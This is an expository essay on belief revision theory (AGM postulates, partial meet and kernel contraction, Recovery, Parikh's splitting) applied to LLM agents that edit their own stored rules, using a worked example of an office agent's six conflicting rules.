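# Belief revision theory and the rules a self-editing agent may retract

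## What does it mean for an agent to retract one of its own rules?

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic, shared between philosophy and computer science, that studies how a body of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. It took shape in the 1980s, and its first subjects included databases and legal codes. A newer possible subject is the self-editing agent, which stores rules between tasks and can add, change or delete them itself. Today such an agent is usually a large language model with tools. It will eventually face a case in which it cannot follow all its rules, and must then decide which to drop.

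### Agents that write their own rules

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless the surrounding software puts it back into the text the model reads. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how this works in Claude Code, a programming agent. People write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own folder of notes on corrections it has received, the user's preferences and the state of the project. The software loads an index of those notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of every session. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a similar system on a smaller scale. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the agent has one file of up to 2,200 characters for its own notes and another of up to 1,375 for a profile of the user. The software copies both files into the agent's prompt when a session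 begins, and the agent has a tool for adding, patching or removing entries.

Research systems often explicitly define the operations for changing rules. One prompt in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) shows a model a successful and a failed attempt at a task and asks it for general rules. Every line of the answer must begin with AGREE, REMOVE, EDIT or ADD, and the first three take the number of an existing rule. In *MAC* (2026), model-driven components maintain a list of rules for labelling data. They add, edit or remove one rule at a time and keep the change only if the labels then match the correct answers better.

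All these agents read the list, act, and then edit the list. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the editing step as M<sub>t+1</sub> = U(M<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>), where M<sub>t</sub> is the present state of the memory, x<sub>t</sub> the input, a<sub>t</sub> the agent's action, o<sub>t</sub> the feedback from the environment and r<sub>t</sub> any reward. According to the survey, U must do more than append entries. It should also resolve contradictions and sometimes delete entries, because what the agent writes affects its later decisions, and one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

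### Six rules and a weekly report

Suppose that an office agent has written down six rules. They apply to any item the agent handles.

- r1: If the item contains customer data (c), the agent does not send it outside the company (not s).
- r2: If the item is the weekly report (w), the agent sends it outside, to the auditor (s).
- r3: If the item is the weekly report (w), the agent does not log it (not l).
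- r4: If the item contains customer data (c), the agent logs it (l).
- r5: If the item is a code change, the agent tests it.
- r6: If the item is a set of meeting notes, it is in English.

Belief revision theory treats such rules as sentences from which other sentences follow. It has few basic terms, and the six rules provide an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | A sentence follows from others if it must be true whenever they all are | From r1 and "this item contains customer data" it follows that the agent does not send this item outside |
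| Consistency | No contradiction follows from the set | r1 and r2 are consistent; with "this item is a weekly report containing customer data" added, they are not |
| Rule base, R | The finite list of rules the agent has written down | r1 to r6 and nothing else |
| Belief set, K | Everything that follows logically from the agent's beliefs or rules; Cn(R) is the belief set of R | Cn(R) contains "if the item is the weekly report, the agent sends it outside and does not log it", which is nowhere on the list |
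| Expansion, K + p | Adding p and its consequences while removing nothing | Adding "if the item is an invoice, the agent archives it" |
| Contraction, K ÷ q | Removing enough that q no longer follows | Giving up the claim that the agent tests code changes, without adopting the claim that it leaves them untested |
| Revision, K * p | Adding p and removing whatever would make the result inconsistent | Accepting that this item is a weekly report containing customer data, and giving up whatever excluded it |

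A belief set is infinite, so no agent could hold one in memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what someone is committed to believing, which is usually far more than the person has thought of. Our office agent is likewise committed to more than its six lines.

One of those commitments causes trouble. Imagine an item that is a weekly report and also contains customer data. By r2 the agent sends it outside, and by r1 it does not. If both rules hold, there can be no such item, so r1 and r2 together imply

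q: no item is both w and c.

The other two rules, r3 and r4, also imply q on their own. If w and c were both true, the agent would log the item under r4 and not log it under r3. In symbols, ¬(w ∧ c) follows from c → ¬s and w → s, and also from w → ¬l and c → l.

As long as weekly reports contain only totals, q is harmless. The six rules are consistent, the agent can obey all of them, and it may never have inferred q. When a weekly report arrives with customer data in it, q becomes false, and the agent has to change its rules until they no longer imply q. This change is a contraction by q. The agent cannot make it by deleting q, because q was never one of the listed rules. Deleting r1 is not enough either, because that would remove the bar on sending the report, but q would still follow from r3 and r4.

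Strictly speaking, the news concerns a single item, and taking it in is a revision: the agent wants to add p, "this item is both w and c". The usual recipe for revision, the Levi identity, has two steps:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To revise by p, the agent first contracts by ¬p and then expands by p. The six rules mention no particular item, so any selection of them that excludes this report also excludes every other item of its kind. For the written list, removing ¬p therefore has the same effect as removing q. After that, expanding by p is trivial.

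### Why adding is easy and retracting is hard

Expansion is defined explicitly as K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), which means adding p to the belief set K and taking the logical consequences. Contraction and revision have no such definition in terms of logic alone. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors illustrates the difficulty with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. These entries imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one entry has to go, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Most people would reject the first, relying on what they know about swans and geography.

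If we remove the claim about European swans, we must also decide whether the database should keep "all European swans except this one are white" or only "all except some of the Swedish ones". Likewise, an agent that can edit its rules as well as delete them could delete r1 or rewrite it with an exception for the weekly report.

Legislators face this problem too. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) consider a regulation with two rules: Brasilia is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is compatible with either old rule alone but contradicts what they jointly entail, so the resulting code could keep the first old rule, the second, or neither.

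Lawyers have criteria for resolving such conflicts. A rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. In the Brasilia case, the second criterion keeps the new rule but doesn't determine which of the two old ones to retract. The criteria can also conflict with each other. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new statute that lets private road operators exploit the roadside commercially, and an older one that lets electricity companies run their lines there. The operators have the later statute, but the electricity companies seem to have the more specific one, although one could argue about that. A preference among rules therefore has to come from somewhere other than logic, and even sensible preferences may not settle which rule to retract.

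In practice, the difficulty shows up as growing lists of instructions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software repositories. The average instruction file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once, and afterwards the files grew back faster than before. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) also found that changes to the content of such files are mostly additions, though one format, .cursorrules, loses lines more often than the others. Both people and agents maintain these files, so the figures are only indirect evidence about agents that edit alone.

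The chance that an instruction is deleted falls with age, whereas it would rise if instructions were simply going out of date. Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why an instruction is there. A maintainer who does not know the original reason has to remove the instruction and see what breaks to find out whether it is still needed. Even this test can mislead, because two overlapping instructions may each look dispensable when removing both would do damage. A complete check has to try every subset of the list, which means 64 trials for six rules and about 550 billion for the median file of 39 instructions. The office agent's rules overlap in the same way, since q follows from them in two ways and removing any single rule leaves q in place. The agent can at least work out this overlap by logic, if it has written its rules precisely enough.

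### Where the theory came from

Computer scientists faced the problem when maintaining databases, which have to absorb updates without becoming inconsistent. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 recorded which statements supported which others, and used this record to mark each statement as currently believed or not. In 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among database entries. Meanwhile, philosophers including Levi and William Harper had been asking what makes a change of belief rational, and Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were studying what remains of a legal code when a legislator repeals a norm that follows from several others. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson 1985) combined the work on legal codes with general conditions on belief change that Gärdenfors had been developing, and showed that a certain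 family of operations satisfies exactly those conditions. The theory is known as AGM, after its authors' initials. The next section describes the conditions, which are called postulates.

The early programs had an advantage over the theory because they could be run. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM supplied standards for judging a belief change but little guidance on data structures or on where a system should get the preferences the theory presupposes. Exact revision is also co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every large input. This doesn't matter for a list of six rules, but the missing preferences are a problem for a list of any size.

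### Conflict, harm and lack of room

The weekly report gives the office agent one kind of reason to retract a rule, namely conflict with other rules. An agent that never retracts anything still has to disregard a rule whenever the conflict comes up. It chooses on the spot, perhaps differently each time, and the list doesn't record the choice. Anthropic's documentation warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", and recommends regular reviews to remove such conflicts.

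An agent may also have evidence that a rule does harm. *Decision Context* (2026), which examines stored rules of behaviour for language-model agents, concludes that such rules can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. This happens when a rule comes up in a case it does not fit, or overrides something the agent was already doing correctly. A harmful rule need not contradict anything. Suppose the office agent takes notes at meetings held in Portuguese, for colleagues who read only Portuguese. Rule r6 makes those notes useless to them, yet it is consistent with the other five rules. The complaints are the evidence against it. *MAC* judges every deletion by its results, keeping it if the score goes up, whether or not any rules were in conflict.

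An agent may also retract a rule because it is running out of room. Claude Code measures the index of the agent's notes after every write and, when the index nears its limit, reminds the agent to merge or drop stale entries. If the index exceeds the limit, the write still succeeds, but the next session will not load the excess. Hermes Agent has character limits, and *MAC* has a maximum number of rules. A later section covers such caps, which are fixed in advance regardless of what the rules are about. Even without a hard limit, an agent may have reason to keep its list short. Anthropic advises keeping a CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because, it says, Claude follows longer ones less reliably.

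AGM theory was designed to handle conflict. An AGM operation takes a sentence as its input, either one to accept or one to stop implying, and a conflict supplies that sentence, which here is q. Evidence of harm supplies one only after somebody has weighed the evidence and decided that r6 should go. The theory doesn't cover that weighing, but it applies afterwards, because r6 may follow from other rules that would have to change too. Lack of room supplies no sentence, only the requirement that the list be shorter. The mismatch is clearest with a redundant rule. If the agent had a seventh rule against sending out invoices that contain customer data, r1 would already imply it. Deleting the seventh rule would free a line but leave Cn(R) unchanged, so in terms of the belief set the agent would have retracted nothing.

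## What do the standard (AGM) postulates require when something has to go?

AGM theory provides postulates for rational change and a method for building operations that satisfy them. It doesn't specify which rules the office agent should drop when a weekly report containing customer data arrives. Both the postulates and the method apply to the belief set K, regardless of which sentences the agent wrote down.

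We can stay within propositional logic by letting the letters describe whichever single item the agent is handling. The news p, which is w ∧ c, is then the negation of q.

### The postulates

Six basic postulates govern contraction. In the middle column, q can be any sentence; the right-hand column applies the postulates to the agent's rules.

| Postulate | In symbols | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
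| Closure | K ÷ q = Cn(K ÷ q) | The agent remains committed to whatever follows from what it keeps |
| Success | If q is not a tautology, q ∉ K ÷ q | What remains no longer excludes a weekly report with customer data |
| Inclusion | K ÷ q ⊆ K | The agent adopts no new rule while giving one up |
| Vacuity | If q ∉ K, then K ÷ q = K | If the rules never implied q, the agent leaves them alone |
| Extensionality | If q and q′ are logically equivalent, K ÷ q = K ÷ q′ | "No weekly report has customer data" and "nothing with customer data is a weekly report" call for the same change |
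| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ q) + q | If the agent took q back, all its old commitments would return |

Revision has six of its own.

| Postulate | In symbols | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent is committed to whatever follows from its revised beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts that this weekly report contains customer data |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only the news and what follows from it together with the old rules |
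| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the news is compatible with the rules, the agent adds it and drops nothing |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | The agent does not end up both sending and not sending the report |
| Extensionality | If p and p′ are logically equivalent, K * p = K * p′ | The wording of the news makes no difference |

The Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, builds a revision from a contraction. If the contraction meets its six conditions, the revision meets the six for revision. *General Belief Revision*, by Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, also gives the Harper identity, K ÷ q = K ∩ (K * ¬q), which builds a contraction from a revision. To give up q, the agent keeps only the old beliefs it would still hold if it learned that q was false.

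Most of these conditions look harmless, but several are open to dispute. A later section covers doubts about Success. Vacuity is questionable too, as Fermé and Hansson (2018) show in *Criticism of the Model*. In their example, Valentina is unsure whether her husband is faithful but believes that he loves her. When she learns that he is unfaithful, she stops believing that he loves her. The two beliefs are logically compatible, so Vacuity requires her to keep both. The complaints about r6, the rule that meeting notes are in English, raise the same problem, because r6 stays if the agent merely revises by "colleagues cannot read these notes".

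Each basic postulate deals with one input at a time. An agent could meet all six and still withhold the report on learning that it contains customer data, yet send it on learning that it contains customer data and is in English. Two supplementary postulates connect the responses to different inputs. For any sentences a and b:

- Superexpansion: K * (a ∧ b) ⊆ (K * a) + b.
- Subexpansion: if ¬b ∉ K * a, then (K * a) + b ⊆ K * (a ∧ b).

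Together they mean that if b is compatible with what the agent believes after learning a, learning both at once has the same result as learning a and then simply adding b. So if the news about customer data leaves the agent with no view on the report's language, also learning that the report is in English cannot reverse the decision to withhold it. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that Inclusion and Vacuity are the special case in which a is a tautology. Hans Rott found that, given the six basic postulates, the two are equivalent to requiring that K * (a ∨ b) be K * a, K * b, or what those two have in common. An agent that learns only that the report contains either customer data or salaries must therefore end up with the beliefs it would have after learning one of these, or with the beliefs common to both cases.

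### Remainders and selection

Alchourrón and colleagues also showed how to build a contraction. Their method, partial meet contraction, has three steps:

1. Form all the remainders, the largest subsets of K that do not imply q. The set of them is written K ⊥ q.
2. Apply a selection function, γ, which picks the remainders most worth keeping. It must pick at least one.
3. Keep only what all the selected remainders have in common: K ÷ q = ⋂γ(K ⊥ q).

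If q is a tautology, there are no remainders and K stays as it is.

The office agent's rules mention eight properties: w, c, s and l, plus being a code change, being tested, being meeting notes and being in English. A complete description of an item settles all eight. K excludes some descriptions, including every one in which w and c are both true. To stop implying q, the agent has to readmit at least one description in which both are true. A remainder readmits exactly one, because readmitting more would mean giving up more beliefs than necessary. The other six properties can each be true or false, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 remainders.

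Which of the first four rules a remainder contains depends on what the readmitted description has the agent do with the report.

| What happens to the report | Rules kept | Rules lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sent and logged | r2, r4 | r1, r3 |
| Sent, not logged | r2, r3 | r1, r4 |
| Not sent, logged | r1, r4 | r2, r3 |
| Neither sent nor logged | r1, r3 | r2, r4 |

A remainder can also lose r5 or r6. For example, if the readmitted description is of a weekly report that is also an untested code change, the remainder loses r5 too, although r5 has nothing to do with the conflict.

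Suppose the agent cares most about protecting customer data and keeping a record of it, and sees no reason to change r5 or r6. Its selection function then picks the nine remainders in which r5 and r6 hold and the report is logged but not sent. Their intersection contains r1, r4, r5 and r6 but not r2 or r3. When the agent adds p, it follows that the agent logs this report and does not send it.

A representation theorem shows that an operation on a belief set meets the six basic contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Anyone who accepts the six postulates is therefore committed to some selection function, even if nobody has written it down. The supplementary postulates correspond to selecting the best remainders for every input according to a single transitive preference relation. The basic six don't require such a relation, which is why *When is an Example a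 Counterexample?* (2013) calls them "much too permissive" by themselves. An entrenchment ordering, described in a later section, is one way to supply that relation.

### Keeping one remainder or intersecting them all

Maxichoice contraction, which Alchourrón and Makinson had studied before the 1985 paper, limits the loss of information by keeping a single remainder whole, but it preserves too much. Before the news, the agent believed that no item was both w and c, so it was trivially committed to "if an item is both, it is in English" and to "if an item is both, it is not in English". A remainder keeps exactly one sentence from every such pair. As soon as the agent adds p, it therefore has an opinion on everything its vocabulary can express. It has learned only that a report contains customer data, but it now also has a view on whether the report is in English and whether it is a code change.

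Maxichoice contraction can also discard an unrelated belief. The Informational Turn's *Respecting Relevance in Belief Change* describes a belief set generated by two independent sentences, a and b. One maxichoice contraction by a leaves only the consequences of "a if and only if b". The agent therefore loses b as well, and if it then learns that a is false, it will conclude that b is false.

The opposite policy, full meet contraction, selects every remainder and keeps only what they all share. It treats the options equally, which may seem fair when the agent has no preferences. For the office agent, it readmits all 64 descriptions. Each of the six rules survives only with the same exception attached, so that even r5 now reads "the agent tests a code change, unless the item is also a weekly report containing customer data". When the agent adds p, the exception applies to every rule. The agent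 then believes only that the item is a weekly report containing customer data, and what follows from that. It has no instructions left about sending, logging or doing anything else with the item.

The nine selected remainders avoid both results because they are the same on sending and logging and differ on matters about which the agent had no view.

### What Recovery preserves

Whichever remainders the agent selects, Recovery puts a lower limit on what it keeps. Take r2, which is w → s:

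1. r2 belongs to K.
2. By Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ q) + q, so r2 follows from K ÷ q together with q.
3. If a sentence follows from some premises together with q, then "if q, then that sentence" follows from those premises alone. So q → r2 follows from K ÷ q.
4. By Closure, q → r2 belongs to K ÷ q.
5. Written out, q → r2 is ¬(w ∧ c) → (w → s), which is equivalent to (w ∧ ¬c) → s.

The last line means that the agent sends the weekly report outside if it contains no customer data. The same steps turn r1 into "if an item contains customer data and is not the weekly report, the agent does not send it outside". Rules r3 and r4 get matching exceptions. So even if the agent gives up r2 entirely, under AGM theory it still keeps a version of r2 with an exception for a weekly report that contains customer data.

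Every remainder contains q → r2, and so does every intersection of remainders. Suppose that a remainder X lacked q → r2. Since X is as large as it can be without implying q, adding q → r2 would make it imply q. X would then already imply (q → r2) → q, which is logically equivalent to q, but X does not imply q.

The derivation relies on each letter describing one item at a time. If q is a single statement about all items, Recovery guarantees only "if no weekly report anywhere contains customer data, the agent sends every weekly report", which is useless once any weekly report contains customer data. To get a usable exception for the other reports, the agent has to apply the theory item by item or choose its remainders to produce one.

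### Cleopatra's children and George's crimes

Recovery seems helpful for the office agent because it produces the exception that a careful person would write. It also suits a case that Fermé and Hansson describe, in which someone feels in a pocket for a latchkey, doesn't find it, and stops believing it is there. When they find it half a second later, all their old beliefs should return.

Recovery is less plausible in an example due to Sven Ove Hansson. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a historical novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. Later, a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel. This happens because every remainder contains sentences such as "if she had a child,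 she had a son".

In Hansson's other example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and hence a criminal, until new information leads them to give up "George is a criminal". Recovery preserves the belief "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". If the person then learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they must conclude again that he is a mass murderer.

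The office agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the report with customer data leads it to check where r2 came from, and it finds that it copied the rule from another company's manual. It now has no reason to send any weekly report outside. But if it contracts only by q, it still has a rule to send out the weekly reports that contain no customer data.

Makinson replied that the counterexamples to Recovery rely on one belief being held only because of another. A belief set doesn't record reasons, and he considered Recovery acceptable for a "naked" theory, meaning one without them. Hansson answered that real beliefs always come with reasons, so there are no naked examples to support Recovery either. Hansson's answer seems right for agents that edit their own rules, since they need to know why they have a rule before they can judge whether an exception is enough.

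Glaister (2000) replies differently in *Recovery recovered*, arguing that the conflict with intuition is "merely apparent" because the examples misdescribe what the person gives up. The reader who discovers that the book is a novel gives up "Cleopatra had a child" as well as "if she had a daughter, she had a son" and the converse. With those gone, the belief that she had a son does not return. Makinson, reviewing the paper, suggested that the two replies might have something in common, since the context of a conversation may show that a person means to drop a belief along with everything that depends on it. On Glaister's account, the office agent should contract by the exception-bearing version of r2 as well as by q. That works, but much of the difficulty then lies in deciding which sentences to remove, which the agent has to do before the theory can help.

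Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, distinguish cases by where the information comes from. The old beliefs should return if the source that denied Cleopatra had children later retracts the denial, but they need not return if the new information comes from someone else. Similarly, if a colleague says the weekly report contains customer data and then admits to having opened the wrong file, the agent has lost its only reason for changing anything.

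On one reading of contraction, Recovery is hard to deny. Bonanno's (2023) *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* takes K ÷ q to contain whatever the agent believes now and would also believe if it supposed q were false. When the agent drops the supposition, it naturally returns to K. Bonanno allows that Recovery may be open to question when contraction is an actual change of belief, and deleting a rule from a file is an actual change.

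Abandoning Recovery doesn't work well, because the other five postulates alone allow an agent to respond to any unwanted consequence by giving up everything except tautologies. A natural substitute would be a rule that the agent may drop a belief only if that belief helps to imply q. Fermé and Hansson report that on belief sets, two versions of this rule, Relevance and core-retainment, are each equivalent to Recovery given the other postulates, although they seem weaker. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) finds that Recovery still follows from Relevance in a logic that tolerates contradictions. On written lists, Recovery and Relevance are not equivalent, as the next section explains.

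The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers severe withdrawal the most plausible contraction on belief sets that avoids Recovery, but it has a strange side effect: of any two beliefs that are not tautologies, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. If the office agent could drop r5 and keep r6, then dropping r6 would also remove r5, even though one is about testing code and the other about the language of notes. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery.

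### How little the postulates settle

Rott observes in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the argument over Recovery matters less for revision. When the agent uses contraction as the first step of the Levi identity, it then adds ¬q. A sentence such as q → r2 is then true only because q is false, and has no bearing on the report in hand. Whether the agent sends that report depends entirely on which remainders it selected.

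The postulates barely restrict this selection. The agent may select any non-empty set of the 64 remainders, and each set gives a different result, so the agent has 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 permissible responses to one report, or more than 18 quintillion. The supplementary postulates don't reduce this number, because they only restrict how responses to different inputs relate to each other.

The postulates allow the agent to forget everything when p contradicts K. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh 1999) calls this the trivial update. If p is consistent with K, the agent adds it; otherwise the agent discards K and keeps only Cn({p}). The result is closed and consistent, contains p, and contains nothing beyond K + p. The agent also loses nothing when there is no conflict. The operation therefore meets all six basic postulates. In terms of remainders, it is full meet contraction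 followed by expansion.

A revision operation that keeps only p and its consequences whenever p conflicts with K also meets the two supplementary postulates. This follows from a theorem of Adam Grove's, which Delgrande and colleagues restate in terms of possible worlds, here the complete descriptions of an item. An operation satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it can be defined by a ranking of worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit K at the top. Revising by p means moving to the most plausible worlds in which p is true. The theorem allows a ranking in which all the worlds that don't fit K are equally plausible. Under that ranking, if p conflicts with K, all the worlds in which p is true are equally plausible, so the agent is left believing only p and its consequences.

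### Parikh's repair

Parikh's remedy is to confine a revision to the subject it concerns. If someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and sees no connection between the two, meeting Susan and finding she is not beautiful should not affect the belief about Barbara.

The formal version divides the vocabulary. Two separate vocabularies L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> split K if there are sentences A in L<sub>1</sub> and B in L<sub>2</sub> such that K = Cn({A, B}). Parikh proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, which divides it into as many unrelated subjects as possible. His axiom P covers news p that belongs entirely to L<sub>1</sub>:

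K * p = (Cn({A}) *′ p) + B,

where *′ is a revision carried out within L<sub>1</sub>. The agent revises what it believes about the first subject and keeps its beliefs about the second. Parikh shows that some operation satisfies both this axiom and the six basic postulates. The trivial update fails, because it would discard the belief about Barbara.

The office agent's vocabulary splits into three parts. The first contains w, c, s and l, which r1 to r4 tie together, the second covers testing code, and the third covers the language of meeting notes. The news about customer data belongs to the first part, so axiom P protects r5 and r6. The agent can now decide only what to believe about sending and logging, and the number of permissible responses falls from more than 18 quintillion to 15. Four of these settle both questions, and the other 11 leave at least one open. One of the 15 is to forget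 r1 to r4, since the axiom allows the trivial update within the affected part.

This protection is also easy to lose. If the agent added a rule to log every code change, the word "log" would connect testing with customer data. The first two parts would merge, and axiom P would no longer protect r5. The split also depends on which statements we treat as basic. In Parikh's example, two children have gone to the cinema together, and it may be more natural to treat "both are home or neither is" as a basic statement than each child's whereabouts separately.

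Parikh leaves out the two supplementary postulates because he doubts that they fit this approach. Suppose that someone believes a and not b, where a and b are unrelated, and then learns "not a, or b". This conflicts with the two beliefs taken together, so the person may suspend judgement on both a and b. Adding "a or b" then yields b but does not restore a. But the two pieces of news together are equivalent to b, and a person who learned b directly would have had no reason to give up a. Learning the conjunction at once therefore preserves a belief that is lost by learning one part and then adding the other, which violates Superexpansion. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams also prove, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, that Axiom P is inconsistent with the best-known postulates for repeated revision.

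### Does AGM minimise change?

Delgrande and colleagues take the usual view that AGM revision aims to keep as many old beliefs as possible, and they read Inclusion, Vacuity and the supplementary postulates as expressing that aim. Rott disagrees, calling minimal change a dogma that belief revision theorists recite without following. Inclusion and Vacuity limit change only when the new information is consistent with K. When it contradicts K, he argues, the postulates do not require the agent to preserve any old beliefs.

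Rott also argues that "smallest change" has no clear meaning here. One could list every sentence on which each of two revisions differs from K, and prefer the revision whose list is contained in the other's. Rott proves that when p contradicts K, neither list contains the other. In one response to the weekly report, the trivial update, the agent forgets everything but p. In a second, it also believes that it does not send the report. The first response loses "if an item is a weekly report with customer data, the agent does not send it", which was in K and which the second response keeps. But the second adds "this is a weekly report with customer data and the agent does not send it", which is in neither K nor the first response. Each list therefore includes a sentence the other lacks, so this test does not count the trivial update as a larger change than its rival.

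Rott shows that even if we count only true beliefs, a revision loses as few as possible only if it leaves the agent with an opinion on every question, which is the defect of maxichoice. He argues that AGM theory is really about coherence, both within a belief set and between an agent's responses to different inputs, but he does not argue against caution in giving up beliefs.

Rott's proof doesn't rule out other measures. One could count the rules that the agent loses, which is two if it selects the nine remainders described earlier and all six under the trivial update. Most people would probably use this measure if they had the list of rules in front of them. But K also contains countless consequences of r2, and nothing in K distinguishes the six sentences that the agent wrote from the rest, so counting the lost rules requires information from outside the belief set.

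## Should the agent revise its written list or everything the list implies?

Base revision changes the written list, not the belief set, so it keeps track of which sentences the agent wrote. The approach comes mainly from Sven Ove Hansson and is named after the "belief base", a set of beliefs that need not include its own consequences. The office agent's belief base is its rule base, R. The agent still has a belief set, Cn(R), but it edits only R. A sentence that merely follows from the rules stays in force for as long as the rules imply it.

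The case for revising the written list is that most of the belief set, which is everything the list implies, is not worth defending. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "mere logical consequence" with no standing of its own. An AGM contraction may remove the first sentence and keep the second. A person left with only the second who then learned that Shakespeare was not the author would conclude that Dickens was.

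### Abe and Bob

Two agents whose lists have the same consequences can still end up with different beliefs after learning the same thing. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe has two basic beliefs: the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob shares the first belief, but his second is that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their lists have the same consequences. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Each drops the first belief and keeps the second, so Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to.

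AGM theory can describe this case by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, but it doesn't explain why the functions differ. The lists do, because they show that only Bob's opinion of Ms Smith depended on the party. A written list therefore supplies some of the preferences that AGM theory presupposes.

Hansson's *In defense of base contraction* (1992) adds what he considers the most important reason for using lists, which is that they can account for repeated changes. A later section covers these changes. Almeida and Casals think the theory of base revision is now mature enough to build into working agents.

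### Four remainders instead of 64

Before it can stop implying q, the claim that no weekly report contains customer data, the agent has to find out how its list implies q. A kernel is a smallest set of rules that together imply a given sentence, so removing any rule from a kernel breaks the implication. R has two q-kernels:

- {r1, r2}, which disagree about sending the report;
- {r3, r4}, which disagree about logging it.

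Rules r5 and r6 belong to neither.

A remainder is still a largest subset that does not imply q, but now of R instead of K. Each remainder must break both kernels and lose nothing else, so it drops one rule from each. That gives four remainders, compared with 64 for the belief set, and all four keep r5 and r6.

| Rules dropped | Weekly report with customer data | Weekly report without customer data | Other items with customer data |
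|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r3 | Sent and logged | Sent; no rule on logging | Logged; no rule on sending |
| r1, r4 | Sent, not logged | Sent, not logged | No rule on either |
| r2, r3 | Not sent, logged | No rule on either | Not sent, logged |
| r2, r4 | Not sent, not logged | Not logged; no rule on sending | Not sent; no rule on logging |

In partial meet contraction, the agent again selects some remainders and keeps the rules they share. If it selects all four, which is full meet contraction, it drops r1 to r4 and keeps r5 and r6, so it still tests its code changes. It loses a lot, but less than on the belief set, where full meet contraction left it with no instructions.

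The agent can select from four remainders in 15 ways, but these produce only nine different lists. Four of the lists lack two of the original rules, four lack three, and one lacks all of r1 to r4.

Kernel contraction, also due to Hansson, starts from the rules that cause the trouble. An incision function, σ, selects at least one rule from every kernel, and the agent deletes whatever σ selects:

R ÷ q = R \ σ(R ⫫ q),

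where R ⫫ q is the set of q-kernels. The office agent can delete the first rule of a kernel, the second, or both. With two kernels that makes nine combinations, and they produce the same nine lists as partial meet contraction.

Engineers who repair ontologies arrived at much the same method independently. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in some field, such as medicine, from which software draws inferences, and it needs repair when one of those inferences is wrong. *Optimal Repairs in Ontology Engineering as Pseudo-Contractions in Belief Change* (Baader, 2023) sets out the correspondence. The engineers call a kernel a justification. They delete a minimal hitting set, which is a set of statements that includes at least one from each justification and would miss a justification if any statement were left out of it. The statements that remain in the ontology form a remainder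 in the belief revision sense.

### Which rules may go

Hansson showed that an operation on a list is a partial meet contraction if and only if it meets four postulates. Two of them, Success and Inclusion, carry over from belief sets. The third, Relevance, limits what the agent may drop:

If r is in R but not in R ÷ q, then some set R′ with R ÷ q ⊆ R′ ⊆ R does not imply q, but R′ ∪ {r} does.

In other words, the agent may drop a rule only if adding it back to the rules the agent kept, perhaps with some of the other dropped rules, would bring q back. Core-retainment is slightly weaker because it requires only that R′ be a subset of R, which need not include the rules the agent kept. If we replace Relevance with Core-retainment, the four postulates describe kernel contraction exactly.

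Neither postulate lets the agent drop r5 or r6. If some set of rules implied q only with the help of one of them, a smallest such set would be a kernel containing that rule, and no kernel contains r5 or r6. Each postulate therefore rules out the trivial update, in which the agent discards everything it believed. Both allow the agent to drop all of r1 to r4, since each of these rules helps to imply q.

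If the agent adds a rule to log every code change, r5 keeps this protection because it still belongs to no q-kernel, but it loses the protection that Parikh's axiom gives it.

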